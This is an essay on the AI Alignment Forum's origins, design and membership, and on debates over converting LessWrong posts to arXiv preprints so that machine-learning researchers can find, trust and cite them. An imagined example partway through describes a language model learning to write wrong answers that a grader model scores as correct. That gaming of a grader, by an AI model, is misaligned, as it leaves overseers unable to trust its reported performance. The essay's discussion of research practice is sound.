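# The Alignment Forum and arXiv posting: attempts to make forum-style alignment research legible to machine-learning researchers

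## Forum posts, preprints and what makes research legible

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. Much of its early literature consists of posts on web forums, above all LessWrong, an open discussion site founded in 2009. Machine-learning (ML) researchers, who design and train the systems the posts are about, rarely read or cited them. People in the alignment field tried to change that in two ways. In 2018 the LessWrong team launched the AI Alignment Forum, a separate site where only selected members can post without review. Some authors also began to rewrite their posts as papers for arXiv, the online archive where most ML papers first appear. The question is whether either step led ML researchers to cite this work more or engage with it more in other ways.

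### Why the work began on a forum

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer about the field's distance from universities, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. According to the LessWrong entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion board, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson became the main writers on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, and Yudkowsky used his posts there to start LessWrong in March 2009. LessWrong's stated subject was how to reason better, but writing about AI developed there too. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak. It recovered after a full-time team relaunched the site on new software in late 2017.

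Alignment research had little place in universities. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Haste also discouraged writing papers. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told the magazine that a person who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write them.

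Besides hosting research, the forums helped build a community. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, count online community-building, through web forums and career advice, among the four main activities that hold the AI safety community together. Forum posts are therefore addressed first to people who already belong. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a computer-assisted analysis of the field's output, reports that researchers spread their ideas over several media for the sake of speed, which made the field so opaque that young researchers struggled to enter it. Those researchers wanted to join, and a machine-learning researcher who doesn't has less reason to persist.

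### The post and the paper

A forum post can be a page of speculation or a long technical report, and it usually reads like a conversation among colleagues. Even on the AI Alignment Forum, the stricter of the two sites, a thought is welcome if its author would bring it up at a research workshop or with someone in the same lab, according to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*. Authors write in the first person, often begin by saying how sure they are, and use terms that regulars know from earlier posts, such as "mesa-optimizer" (a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal). They link phrases in the text to their sources instead of citing them formally, as a paper would, and often include no reference list.

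Readers vote on posts, and the score, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays them. Readers also criticize posts in public comments, often within hours, and the author can correct the post in response. Some authors prefer this to what journals offer. One commenter on Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023), a LessWrong post that urges alignment researchers to make their work legible to academics, had just moved over from neuroscience and called waiting for peer review an "insane slowdown".

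An ML paper goes through more stages than a forum post. Its authors format it for a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, because the large conferences matter more than journals in this field, and a few anonymous researchers review it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Meanwhile, the authors post the same PDF on arXiv and news of it spreads on social media. Adam Gleave of the research non-profit FAR.AI said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. The two literatures therefore differ less in speed than forum authors sometimes suggest, and ML researchers also read a lot of work that no reviewer has approved.

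Unlike a forum post, a paper has a standard format, which gives it a place in the citation record. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic writing, matches the entries in each paper's reference list to other works and shows how often each work has been cited. Researchers use these counts to decide what to read, and hiring committees and funders use them to assess applicants.

arXiv itself is older than the web forums by a long way. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991, and it now holds more than three million articles in physics, mathematics, computer science and five other areas, free to read and free to submit to. Two checks stand between an author and publication there. Volunteer moderators, who hold advanced degrees in their subjects, look at whether a submission fits its category, has the form of a scholarly work and would interest researchers in the field; they can move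 it to another category or decline it. Endorsement is a check on the person: an established arXiv author vouches for a newcomer. An email address from a university or research institute used to be enough for a first submission, but since January 2026 first-time authors need the endorsement itself, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported.

Neither moderation nor endorsement on arXiv is peer review. Moderators do not verify results or give authors feedback, and arXiv does not expect endorsers to read the paper in detail. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without it, and many papers remain preprints.

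### Four parts of legibility

Research is legible to outsiders when they can find it, read it, judge it and cite it by the conventions of their own field. Legible research can still be wrong, and *Epistemic legibility*, an essay from the same community that uses the word in a related sense, treats legibility and correctness as independent. Legibility also depends on the reader. David Reber argued in a forum comment that academics face a steep learning curve with forum writing and forum writers an equally steep one with academic papers, and that each group takes its own ignorance of the other as a sign that the other has failed to explain itself.

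An imagined post shows how research can have some of these parts without the others. A writer called "tallowmere" publishes "The grader is asleep" on LessWrong. Tallowmere has trained a small language model to answer questions while a second model marks the answers, and the first model has learned to write wrong answers that the second marks as right. The post calls this "Goodharting the grader", after Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it). It gets eighty votes and forty comments. One commenter finds a bug in the scoring code, and tallowmere reruns the experiment and replaces the graph. Elsewhere, a doctoral student is working on the same problem under the name ML researchers use, "reward hacking".

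The student searches Google Scholar for "reward hacking" and does not find the post, which uses different words and isn't the kind of document Google Scholar mainly indexes. More thorough searches can miss it too. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the safety literature by searching Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. They screened 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 more found by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383. They say the review excludes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they call central platforms for certain communities. A preprint had only a slightly better chance of being included, since arXiv papers could enter mainly through those citations.

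Even people sympathetic to forum writing can find it hard to include in a literature survey. In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong user describes starting from about 350 papers and collecting the roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as AI safety. The user warns that this method underrepresents blog posts and anything without an arXiv version. When a commenter asked for LessWrong posts to be included, the user replied that they had not yet found a good systematic way to gather them.

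Suppose a friend sends the student the link. The post is still hard to read, because its second paragraph relies on three terms the student has never met, each linked to a post that relies on others. The difficulty comes more from missing background than from the format, and a web page has no natural disadvantage here. As one commenter under *Publish or perish* pointed out, many peer-reviewed ML papers come with a blog post for a wider audience. Authors who know the background can misjudge how readable their posts are to outsiders. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* warns, based on a reading test, that texts people inside the community like may not work well for ML researchers.

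Then the student has to decide whether to believe the result. Tallowmere has no known employer and no publication record. A LessWrong regular would see eighty votes and a corrected bug as good signs, and the correction is arguably better evidence of scrutiny than many conference papers offer. The student does not know what eighty votes are worth there. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study by Ahmed and colleagues to describe a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes written rules on verification so that outsiders can challenge its claims. That kind of reputation carries little weight outside the community. Being on LessWrong may even count against the post, because some established academics see the site's users as people who know little but are very confident, according to remarks by Krueger quoted in Transformer.

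If the student wants to build on the experiment, they can cite a web address, but a conference reviewer may question a reference to a pseudonymous post, and the citation may never be counted. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the shortened forum version of the 2022 analysis, includes a request that anyone using its dataset cite the full manuscript. Even when a paper version exists, though, citations may not be credited to it. A commenter on the post about the Claude-read database said that a series of interpretability papers published as web pages was largely missing from arXiv. When told that most of them do have arXiv versions, the commenter explained missing them by saying they have "~0 cites", which was a rough impression and not a count.

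### Cited, read, and taken up

People who argue about legibility often have different goals in mind. One is citation, which dominates the discussion because it is easy to count. Another is for ML researchers to read the work, and a third is for them to change their views or what they work on.

A citation does not show that anyone read the paper carefully. A commenter on *Publish or perish* who works on alignment and neuroscience described reading peer-reviewed papers closely and hearing from an author that perhaps only the referees and close collaborators had done so before. Readers also divide their time unevenly within a paper. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, an Alignment Forum post, recommends spending about equal effort on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and the rest of the paper, on the estimate that each gets a similar total amount of reading time.

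Research can also have influence without being cited. The same commenter had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, but felt confident that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas than if the same hours had gone into journal articles. This is one person's estimate of their own reach, and another participant in the thread replied that the commenter was unusually energetic about approaching people. Still, almost all of this influence would be missing from a citation count. Citations could also rise without any gain in what alignment authors care about. The compiler of the database of nearly 4,000 safety papers judged that most were not substantive and that their authors wrote them mainly to be cited and hired. That is a harsh verdict from a newcomer to the field, but the incentive is real.

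### A change of format and a change of site

If tallowmere turns "The grader is asleep" into a preprint, most of the work will be in the references and the terminology. Compiling a reference list requires reading the ML literature on reward hacking, where tallowmere may find that somebody ran the experiment three years ago. The post's private terms also need translating, since exporting it to a PDF with those terms left in would make it citable but no easier to read. If arXiv's moderators accept the preprint, the student's search can find it. Trust improves less, because acceptance on arXiv doesn't mean the result is correct. The forty comments, including the bug report, stay on the forum.

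When a member promotes a post from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum, the text stays the same, including its vocabulary and links. The promotion is a sign that someone with standing in the field thought the post worth other researchers' time, which helps readers who know how the site chooses its members. It makes little difference to a student who has never heard of the forum and whose search on Google Scholar goes much as before. It is also unclear how much the founders had such a reader in mind. The first aim in the site's statement of purpose, which the EA Forum reproduces in its entry on the Alignment Forum, is to provide a hub where the leading alignment researchers can talk to one another and newcomers can join them.

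## The launch of the Alignment Forum: stated aims and design

The people who built the Alignment Forum explained their aims at length in 2018, in announcements, a list of questions and answers, and replies to comments. A hub where leading alignment researchers talk to one another has no obvious use for an ML researcher outside the field. The site can still look like a rebranding that moved the same research somewhere more respectable, away from LessWrong's other subjects. The builders' statements are evidence of their intentions, but a team that found LessWrong embarrassing might not have said so in public, although the people behind the site's predecessor had done so three years earlier.

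### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

In late 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) opened a small, as yet unnamed research forum. Anyone could read it, but only people with an invitation could post. In *Welcome!*, the first post, Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote that research on "Friendly AI", an older term for alignment, had "never been entirely on topic" on LessWrong. Fallenstein also hoped that the forum would let MIRI share its results sooner. Several were delayed by the need to motivate each result and supply its background in a stand-alone report, rather than by the technical write-up. Regular readers of a specialist forum would already know this material, so MIRI wanted the forum partly to share results without the extra work of making them legible to outsiders.

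The site opened to new contributors on 18 March 2015 as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Agent foundations, MIRI's speciality, is the mathematical study of how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions. In a new welcome post, *Welcome new contributors*, Patrick LaVictoire wrote that many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory and from LessWrong. Newcomers could not post directly at first, but they could link to work published elsewhere. A link became visible to every visitor if enough full contributors liked it, and the administrators let newcomers who had produced good original work post directly. The Alignment Forum later adopted a similar system.

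The remark about LessWrong's image comes from *New forum for MIRI research*, the thread that announced the site to LessWrong's own users. Its opening post gave as one reason for a separate forum that academic researchers sent to LessWrong had wondered why people there were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory. The 2018 announcements contain nothing so direct. The academics sent to LessWrong were apparently interested in decision theory, so they were more likely to be philosophers, logicians or theoretical computer scientists than people who train neural networks.

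The new forum was arguably less welcoming than LessWrong to people who train machine-learning models. An early version of the rules listed recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning as off-topic. One reader warned that this wording could put off AI researchers who were sympathetic to safety work, and another said they would not take part. The revised rules still excluded "general advances" unless they applied directly to one of the forum's subjects. A commenter who was working for MIRI while studying for a master's degree in AI said that a post on whether deep learning systems can learn human values would be welcome, but a post on how well they perform at standard tasks would not. When someone proposed studying recommendation systems, such as those that show whisky adverts to alcoholics, the same commenter agreed that small-scale work on getting such a system to respect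 human values would fit.

MIRI designed its forum with academic readers in mind and tried to help them by removing distractions, but the forum's research did not move closer to the questions that ML researchers were working on.

### The beta and the launch

On 10 July 2018, Raymond Arnold (2018) published *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*, which presented a test version of a replacement for the old site. That site was difficult to maintain, and its design made it harder to bring in new researchers. Its narrow scope had also become a problem, because Arnold described agent foundations as only one approach to alignment and wanted people working on different approaches to be in contact with one another. The LessWrong team and the team behind MIRI's forum had spent several months discussing whether to build the new site on LessWrong's code. Arnold wrote that the research community needed a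 "semi-private forum".

The beta received many more posts than expected on its first day, because participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme were spending that day writing up their ideas. Someone who had visited them to talk about the new forum explained in the comments that the exercise was meant to get them used to sitting down and turning an idea into a blog post. A similar exercise the previous year had produced about two posts. Readers complained that they could not digest so many at once. This opening suggests that the site was not meant to impress sceptical professors, though a beta is weak evidence of how its makers want the finished product to look.

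The full launch followed on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site (Pablo, RyanCarey and Gertler, 2020). Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that one of the team's core goals was to make it easier for new people to start doing technical alignment research. MIRI published the announcement on its own blog and gave up its older forum. The LessWrong team imported that forum's posts and redirected its web addresses to the new site.

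For newcomers, the team had arranged three series of introductory posts, which it called sequences, and released them at a rate of about one post a day:

- *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about.
- *Iterated Amplification*, by Paul Christiano of OpenAI, sets out a way to train capable systems by letting people solve hard problems with the help of weaker AI assistants.
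- *Value Learning*, by Rohin Shah of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, asks whether an AI system can work out what people want, and whether it should try to.

People at three organisations wrote the sequences, which gave the new site a wider range than MIRI's forum had. But all three sequences were introductions for people who wanted to work on alignment.

The team wrote in 2018 that two decades earlier it might have invested heavily in a journal or a conference. It now thought that an online forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review and help the field develop good standards. Comments and votes may well be a better way to find mistakes, but they don't produce the publications that university departments use to recognise academic work. Alignment researchers have since begun planning a journal.

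### Members, promotion and karma

At launch the forum had between 50 and 100 members, and the team said membership would grow rarely and slowly. Members worked at organisations such as MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, or collaborated with people who did. The team did not want to choose new members on its own, so it was in talks with researchers at CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI to find a moderator at each who could invite others. The reason was that these moderators would know the field and their colleagues better than web developers did.

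Several sites already published alignment research, including the blogs of OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team. The Alignment Forum's team complained that none of these sites was set up for discussion among the 50 to 100 specialists working in the field, and that where discussion did take place, nobody could be sure what everyone else already knew.

Non-members cannot post directly to the Alignment Forum, but a member can promote a non-member's LessWrong post so that it appears on both sites. The author still owns the text and can now answer members' comments on it. Promotion also lets the author vote on the Alignment Forum and collect a separate score there. If members often promote an author's work and vote for it, the software recommends the author to the moderators as a possible member.

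That separate score is a second kind of karma. LessWrong shows a main score that combines votes from both sites and a smaller one for the Alignment Forum alone, while the Alignment Forum shows only its own. Arnold justified the split by saying that the second score would better represent what technical researchers thought of a post. This could help an outsider who knew who the voters were, since it separates specialists' opinions from those of LessWrong's general readership.

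In a comment on *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*, one LessWrong user objected to the arrangement's "explicit status stratification" and asked the team at least to hide the marks that set approved people apart. The user did see the appeal of LessWrong as a collection of special-purpose topics from which readers choose what interests them.

In August 2021 the team added another way to contribute to the AI Alignment Forum. According to the forum's FAQ of that year, non-members could now submit a post or comment directly and receive a decision within three days, with at least a one-sentence explanation if it was rejected. In the meantime the submission appeared on LessWrong, where the administrators could see how people responded.

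Full membership remained hard to get. Several existing members had to be excited about a candidate's work first. Working on alignment professionally was not enough, even for someone doing very good work, because every member could promote other people's writing and the team wanted to trust their judgement. In 2018 the team had also invited full-time researchers in adjacent fields to apply through a form on the site. This is the closest the launch material comes to approaching ML researchers, and the team did not offer to present the discussion differently for them.

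### What the first users wanted

The team surveyed the people it had invited to the open beta and received 34 replies. It asked them to imagine seeing one post a day and to score how often each type of content should appear. A score of 1 meant once a year, 3 meant once every month or two, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of the posts they saw.

| Type of content | Mean score |
|---|---|
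| New theoretical alignment research, as at MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New ML-oriented alignment research, as at OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal work with a doubtful or marginal link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
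| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| Ordinary forecasting of when general AI will arrive | 2.2 |

ML-oriented research came a close second, and with 34 respondents a gap of 0.2 means little. Compared with MIRI's forum, where general machine learning was off-topic, this was a real change in what the intended users wanted to read. But the change was in the kind of research, and it gives little evidence about who would read it. Explanations and summaries, the category closest to making work legible, scored below the three most wanted kinds of content, and respondents were rating them for their own use. The survey had no question about what would help a colleague in ordinary ML research.

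Another question bears more directly on the rebranding theory. The team asked whether the link with LessWrong would lead people to contribute more or less to the new forum, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The mean was 3.7 and the median 3, and only one person answered below 3. If all 34 answered, at least half chose 3, and all but one of the others expected the link to make them contribute more. These researchers do not seem to have wanted to distance themselves from LessWrong.

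The 34 invitees who answered the survey were probably the people least likely to want a forum separate from LessWrong. Anyone who disliked LessWrong enough to stay away may have ignored the invitation or the survey, and a researcher can be happy to post next to LessWrong but hesitate to send the link to a head of department. The result still weakens the idea that alignment researchers were asking for a more respectable venue, but the invitees could only guess how LessWrong looked to people outside their circle.

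### Was it a rebranding?

There is a reasonable case that the Alignment Forum was meant to make alignment research more legible to machine-learning researchers. MIRI had given academics' puzzlement as a reason for creating its own forum, which the Alignment Forum took over. The new site had its own address, a sober name and a narrow subject, and its team sought moderators at DeepMind and OpenAI, which ML researchers respected. Visitors who followed a link there would not find Harry Potter fan fiction, as they might on LessWrong. Some of the people involved may well have seen this as an advantage, whether or not they wrote it down.

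When the team launched the Alignment Forum, it wrote very little about making alignment research legible to machine-learning researchers. In the launch material, it used "reputation" to mean karma and mentioned academia as one of the places where alignment researchers already worked. Its stated reasons for wanting another website did not include the standing of LessWrong or the reading habits of the wider ML field. It also did not discuss citations or how a post might appear in Google Scholar, which other people later tried to address.

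The discussion under the beta announcement was mostly about practical matters, especially how the editor handled LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians and ML researchers use for formulas. One user with a long list of complaints about the editor wrote that some of the content of these essays would eventually end up in "actual papers", so users should be able to copy large chunks of a post with only mild reformatting. This user treated a forum post as an early draft and the paper as a separate, later product, and nobody in the discussion proposed that moving to the new site could replace writing papers.

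Another exchange in the thread suggests that contributors did not want to get away from LessWrong. Someone asked whether Alignment Forum authors would see replies left on LessWrong or mostly ignore them, and was told that the forum's posters had asked for the LessWrong comments to be easier to find.

In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, someone writing as one of the people running the Alignment Forum recalled that when it launched, nearly everyone in alignment had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. The goal, as this person remembered it, was to have any public place for alignment discussion. Recollections of motives can be unreliable after five years, but this one agrees with what the team wrote in 2018. On this evidence, the forum was mainly a tool for coordinating existing researchers and training new ones. A better image among ML researchers may have been a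 welcome side effect, but the design did not depend on it.

### Two addresses for one post

The Alignment Forum mirrors its posts to LessWrong, which would have been an odd choice if image had been the main purpose. The two sites share code, a database and user accounts, and whatever a member publishes on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong under the same name, with a small label. On the Alignment Forum, visitors see members' comments and the members' score, while on LessWrong they see everyone's comments, a different score, and links to whatever else users are discussing that day.

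The separation therefore holds only for readers who follow a link to the Alignment Forum and stay on that site. Someone who searches for a post's title may land on the LessWrong copy. An author who uses a pseudonym on LessWrong also appears under it on the Alignment Forum.

The Alignment Forum's separation from LessWrong disappears for outsiders who want to reply, although they are the readers whom a rebranding would most need to keep away from LessWrong. In 2018, a non-member, such as an ML professor who had spotted a mistake in a post's experiment, could not comment on the Alignment Forum, and the team advised non-members to comment on LessWrong instead. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit comments on the Alignment Forum itself, but these still appear on LessWrong while they wait for review.

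MIRI's older forum ran on its own software and did not copy posts to LessWrong, so it was more separate from LessWrong than its successor, the Alignment Forum. Much of that separation ended when the LessWrong team imported the old posts into the shared database. Anyone can now read Fallenstein's *Welcome!*, which mentions research that was never quite on topic at LessWrong, on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong.

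One commenter on the beta wished for a LessWrong where everyone could invent their own karma scores and filters, and the Alignment Forum would be just the view a reader gets by restricting the site to a certain set of people. This was close to what the team had built. Such a filter is useful to someone who already reads LessWrong and wants less of it, but it makes little difference to an ML researcher who reads none of it.

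Mirroring made sense given the team's stated aims. Newcomers could watch specialists argue without interrupting them, and specialists could notice newcomers who had something to add. Without the link to LessWrong, the team would have had to find future members elsewhere. They gave up a separate identity in exchange for a supply of new researchers, which was probably the right choice for a site meant to bring people into the field.

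### Growth, and talk of closing

Shortly before its third anniversary in 2021, the AI Alignment Forum had about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments by several hundred researchers. That is nearly two posts and more than eight comments a day since launch. The 34 people in the original survey had predicted about one post and three comments a day between them, but they were forecasting only their own activity, so the figures are not directly comparable. The forum still had only 50 to 100 members, so most of the several hundred contributors must have been non-members. Since direct submissions had only just opened, most of their work was presumably promoted from LessWrong. Nobody has shown that this route brought in many people from the wider ML field, and the counts do not separate those people from newcomers who were already on LessWrong.

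The team's description of the site had also grown more ambitious. The team now hoped the forum would be the foremost "publication destination" for alignment and serve as the field's archive and library. It claimed even higher standards than LessWrong's. An independent board that included representatives of major alignment organisations oversaw major decisions. This description is closer to how a journal describes itself than anything from 2018. The material for newcomers had not kept up as well. One reader who took the FAQ's reading list literally in late 2021 reported that its first item, *Embedded Agency*, was a confusing introduction to alignment. Others pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, which by then was a large part of the field. A team member agreed that the list needed work but had not yet found the time to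 improve it.

In the 2023 discussion, the site's future was in doubt. The discussion began with a complaint that mirroring made no sense once LessWrong started to expect newcomers to know its core texts, because nobody should have to read the Sequences before writing about interpretability on the Alignment Forum. Someone replied for the team that the forum had never been intended as the central place for all alignment discussion. The field had grown much bigger, and the respondent now rather wished that alignment researchers had another forum, which would leave LessWrong freer to shape its own culture. Possible changes included renaming the Alignment Forum, making it broader and more independent, or shutting it down and leaving the niche to others.

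In this thread, someone on the LessWrong side wanted more distance from the researchers, whereas in the rebranding story the researchers need protection from LessWrong's reputation. The same person preferred to read about interpretability from people with a grounding in probability theory, causality and the philosophy of science, skills that they said were not standard among ML researchers. By contrast, another user complained that they were not allowed to post on the Alignment Forum, and felt that decent AI posts on LessWrong were getting lost among too many others.

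The forum was still in use in 2025, when it carried *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, a guide to the kind of publication that its founders had passed over in favour of a website. That year, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh still counted the forum among the central platforms for parts of the safety community. Its activity in 2025 and 2026 is harder to quantify because the site's FAQ still gives the totals from 2021.

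## The arguments for and against putting forum posts on arXiv

Promoting a post to the Alignment Forum did not change its format or its chance of appearing in an academic search. To address this, a LessWrong user writing as JanB proposed in August 2022 that authors also put suitable posts from either site on arXiv. David Krueger went further in *Publish or perish* (2023) and suggested making researchers' funding depend on doing so. Many of their critics agreed that outsiders should be able to follow alignment research, but thought that papers were a slow way to reach them and were not widely read.

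### JanB's case, link by link

JanB mainly argued that a preprint gets more readers, which leads more people to build on the research and perhaps brings useful feedback from outside the alignment community. This depends on format, which affects whether search engines and mailing lists pick up the work, and on whether ML researchers trust the work once they find it.

Google Scholar covers arXiv but few forum posts, so someone searching there for a subject is more likely to find a preprint. A former research consultant supported this point in the comments, saying that when they summarised published evidence for government and industry, they almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and the publication databases did not index. Another user doubted that arXiv would add much, because a search for a topic in AI safety already brings up LessWrong and the Alignment Forum at the top. The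 two were probably describing different searches, since someone who types an alignment term into an ordinary search engine may well find a post that a literature review compiled from a database will miss.

A preprint also reaches people who were not looking for it. Many ML researchers keep up with arXiv through newsletters and sites such as arXiv Sanity, which sorts and recommends new papers, and social media accounts share the ones about safety. The preprint format helps put a title and abstract in front of researchers, but they still have to decide whether to open the paper.

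The third benefit was that a preprint can collect citations, which search engines show next to its title. JanB expected that people who see that others have cited a paper would be more likely to read it, and that some of them would then cite it themselves. This effect depends on readers treating citations as a sign of quality, and it doesn't help a paper that has none. If the effect is strong, small early differences will also grow, so a few posts converted to preprints could collect most of the citations while the typical one collects hardly any.

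One of two smaller benefits JanB listed was a source that ML authors are willing to cite, since a reference to arXiv looks more credible in a conference paper than one to LessWrong. That credibility comes more from convention than from peer review. JanB thought an arXiv reference would also look more credible on Wikipedia. A commenter later complained on the EA Forum that many of the community's concepts cannot have Wikipedia articles because academic publications have not covered them. A preprint by a concept's inventor might not solve that.

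The other was credit for the idea. JanB worried, without being sure, that someone could build a little on a forum post and then claim the whole contribution, because forum posts might not count as publications. JanB gave no example of this. An academic on the EA Forum had earlier said that idea theft was perhaps common, but thought most ideas were too complex for anyone but their author to use.

A reader added a benefit that JanB had not listed. The reader argued that sharing a LessWrong link identifies the sender with "a somewhat weird group" and sharing an arXiv link does not, so researchers might take the arXiv version at face value. Such a messenger effect, in which the person or site behind a text influences how readers judge it, could help a post whose wording barely changes, although the author's name would still be unfamiliar.

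The claims about search and feeds are the best supported, because they follow from how the services work. The claims about trust depend on how ML researchers behave, and JanB gave reasons to expect that behaviour but no measurements of it.

### Which posts JanB had in mind

JanB thought that most LessWrong posts should not be on arXiv and that the bar there should be higher than on either forum. JanB thought conversion would be most useful for research meant for a wider audience than LessWrong's readers. The examples included long conceptual reports, such as Joe Carlsmith's on the risk from power-seeking AI, which reached arXiv more than a year after it was first published. JanB thought Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI might arrive and Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, neither of which was on arXiv yet, should also be there. JanB also named experimental work,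 such as a study by the non-profit Redwood Research on training a model to avoid rare but serious failures.

JanB suggested that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a technical report by the Alignment Research Center, "should maybe be on arXiv", but admitted to not having read it. A commenter found the report rambling and wondered whether something better would replace it within two years. JanB thought a magazine or a popular data-science site would suit another essay by Cotra, on how ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover, better than arXiv. The essay was meant for the wider AI community but did not look much like a research article.

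Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, supported the proposal for what he called "our very best content" but wanted a stricter bar than JanB's. As a rule of thumb, he would keep a post off arXiv unless it had taken more than 300 hours of work. One of his worries was how arXiv's moderators would react if alignment researchers started submitting half-formed thoughts.

JanB had said that posting to arXiv sometimes took very little work, since the author could make a PDF and, if everything went well, submit it in under an hour. One mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said submission usually took less than 15 minutes, but that is the time to upload a finished paper. Authors who converted posts reported spending dozens of hours or more, and some were rejected. When someone complained in 2023 that the advice was misleading, JanB defended a more accurate but much narrower claim, saying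 that the advice was aimed at posts that already looked like papers and that these were not vanishingly rare.

### Krueger's case for academic standards

Krueger based *Publish or perish* on a condensed version of a few conversations with AI safety researchers outside universities and the big AI companies. He had told them to write up their work properly and submit it to ML venues. Transformer later listed their three replies: everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, they did not know how to write ML papers, and they were too busy. Krueger was recalling only a few conversations, so his account is weak evidence of how common each reason is.

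Krueger answered the first reply by saying that these researchers could not know who else might contribute. He argued that people with valuable expertise were working in ML and taking safety more seriously because of progress in AI, so an accessible write-up could recruit people its authors had never met. His answer to the second was that the researchers should learn to write papers or hire someone who could. He treated the third as a problem of incentives and concluded that their funding should depend on legible outputs.

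One reader objected that thousands of academics already had funding on those terms and asked what a dozen more would add. Another replied that those academics were not being paid to do the right kind of work. This answers the question about numbers but leaves open whether researchers would keep doing that work once funders judged them on papers, since a condition on funding can change what people study as well as how they write it up.

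Krueger's most contentious suggestion was that not publishing gives researchers a moat against competition, because anyone who wants to work on the subject has to talk to them, and someone more skilled is less likely to make their research obsolete. Critics pointed out that forum posts are free to read and that academic journals, with their paywalls and cryptic style, have more of a moat. One critic thought researchers were sincere about how much effort publishing takes. If they were deceiving themselves, the critic thought it more likely that they exaggerated the effort because writing papers is boring.

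Krueger replied that researchers were acting in a way that created a moat, though not necessarily because they wanted one, and that more competition would push them to write more clearly. This weaker claim holds only if outsiders find the posts harder to use than papers, even though the posts are free. Their complaints about vocabulary and missing background make that plausible. The critic who had defended the researchers' sincerity later agreed with Krueger that more of them should publish, saying that the plan had been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, but time had now run out.

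Several commenters had called academic formatting a matter of jumping through hoops. Krueger added a note to the post conceding that there was an element of this, but said that it missed the value that standards of presentation and rigour have for academics. He left the details for another occasion, and other people in the thread supplied some:

- A researcher who writes for both forums and reviewed journals said that reviewed work forces them to think more clearly. In their view it is easy to mistake forum work for progress when reviewers would quickly show it to be half thought-out or a repeat of existing research.
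- Someone else valued the habit of comparing new results with earlier ones, because it helps safety research to accumulate. They added that ML researchers are often bad at this themselves.
- A commenter working in mainstream ML had found academic style frustrating as a graduate student, but often found research on LessWrong even harder to understand. Colleagues in ML had told them the same.

Researchers outside the forum also complain about repeated work. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of ML that deals with text, say that newcomers to interpretability avoid the mainstream venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. A related-work section helps readers notice what an author has missed, though it does not guarantee that the author has read the literature.

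One participant had shown forum articles to people working in ML. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found the text too loosely connected to code and mathematics to judge, and were too unsure of its meaning to call it wrong. A new layout might soften the first reaction, but addressing the second would require rewriting the articles, and participants disagreed over the effort involved.

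### Research time and the public good

The alignment researcher who also works on neuroscience made the most developed objection to *Publish or perish*. They divided research into three activities: figuring things out, communicating the results to people already worried about existential risk, and communicating them to the ML community. They agreed the third deserves some time, but guessed that, for some people and projects, getting results into an ML conference would halve the time left for the other two, or cut it by much more if it also changed what the researcher chose to study.

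The objector added that the third activity would go on anyway, because university computer scientists who worry about existential risk, such as Krueger, talk to ML researchers all the time and would spread good ideas. They compared alignment researchers with climate modellers, who should spend most of their time improving models with other modellers, in the field's own jargon, and can leave popular books to people who enjoy writing them. But ML researchers build the systems that alignment researchers study, so they are closer to colleagues in a neighbouring department than to the general public, which weakens the comparison.

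A defender of publication replied that the objector was doing the wrong calculation, because publication is a public good. Most of the benefit goes to other people, while the author bears the downsides. Authors who consider only their own interests publish when their own benefit outweighs those downsides. Leaving other effects aside, the field gains whenever the combined benefit to the author and everyone else outweighs them, so these authors will publish too little.

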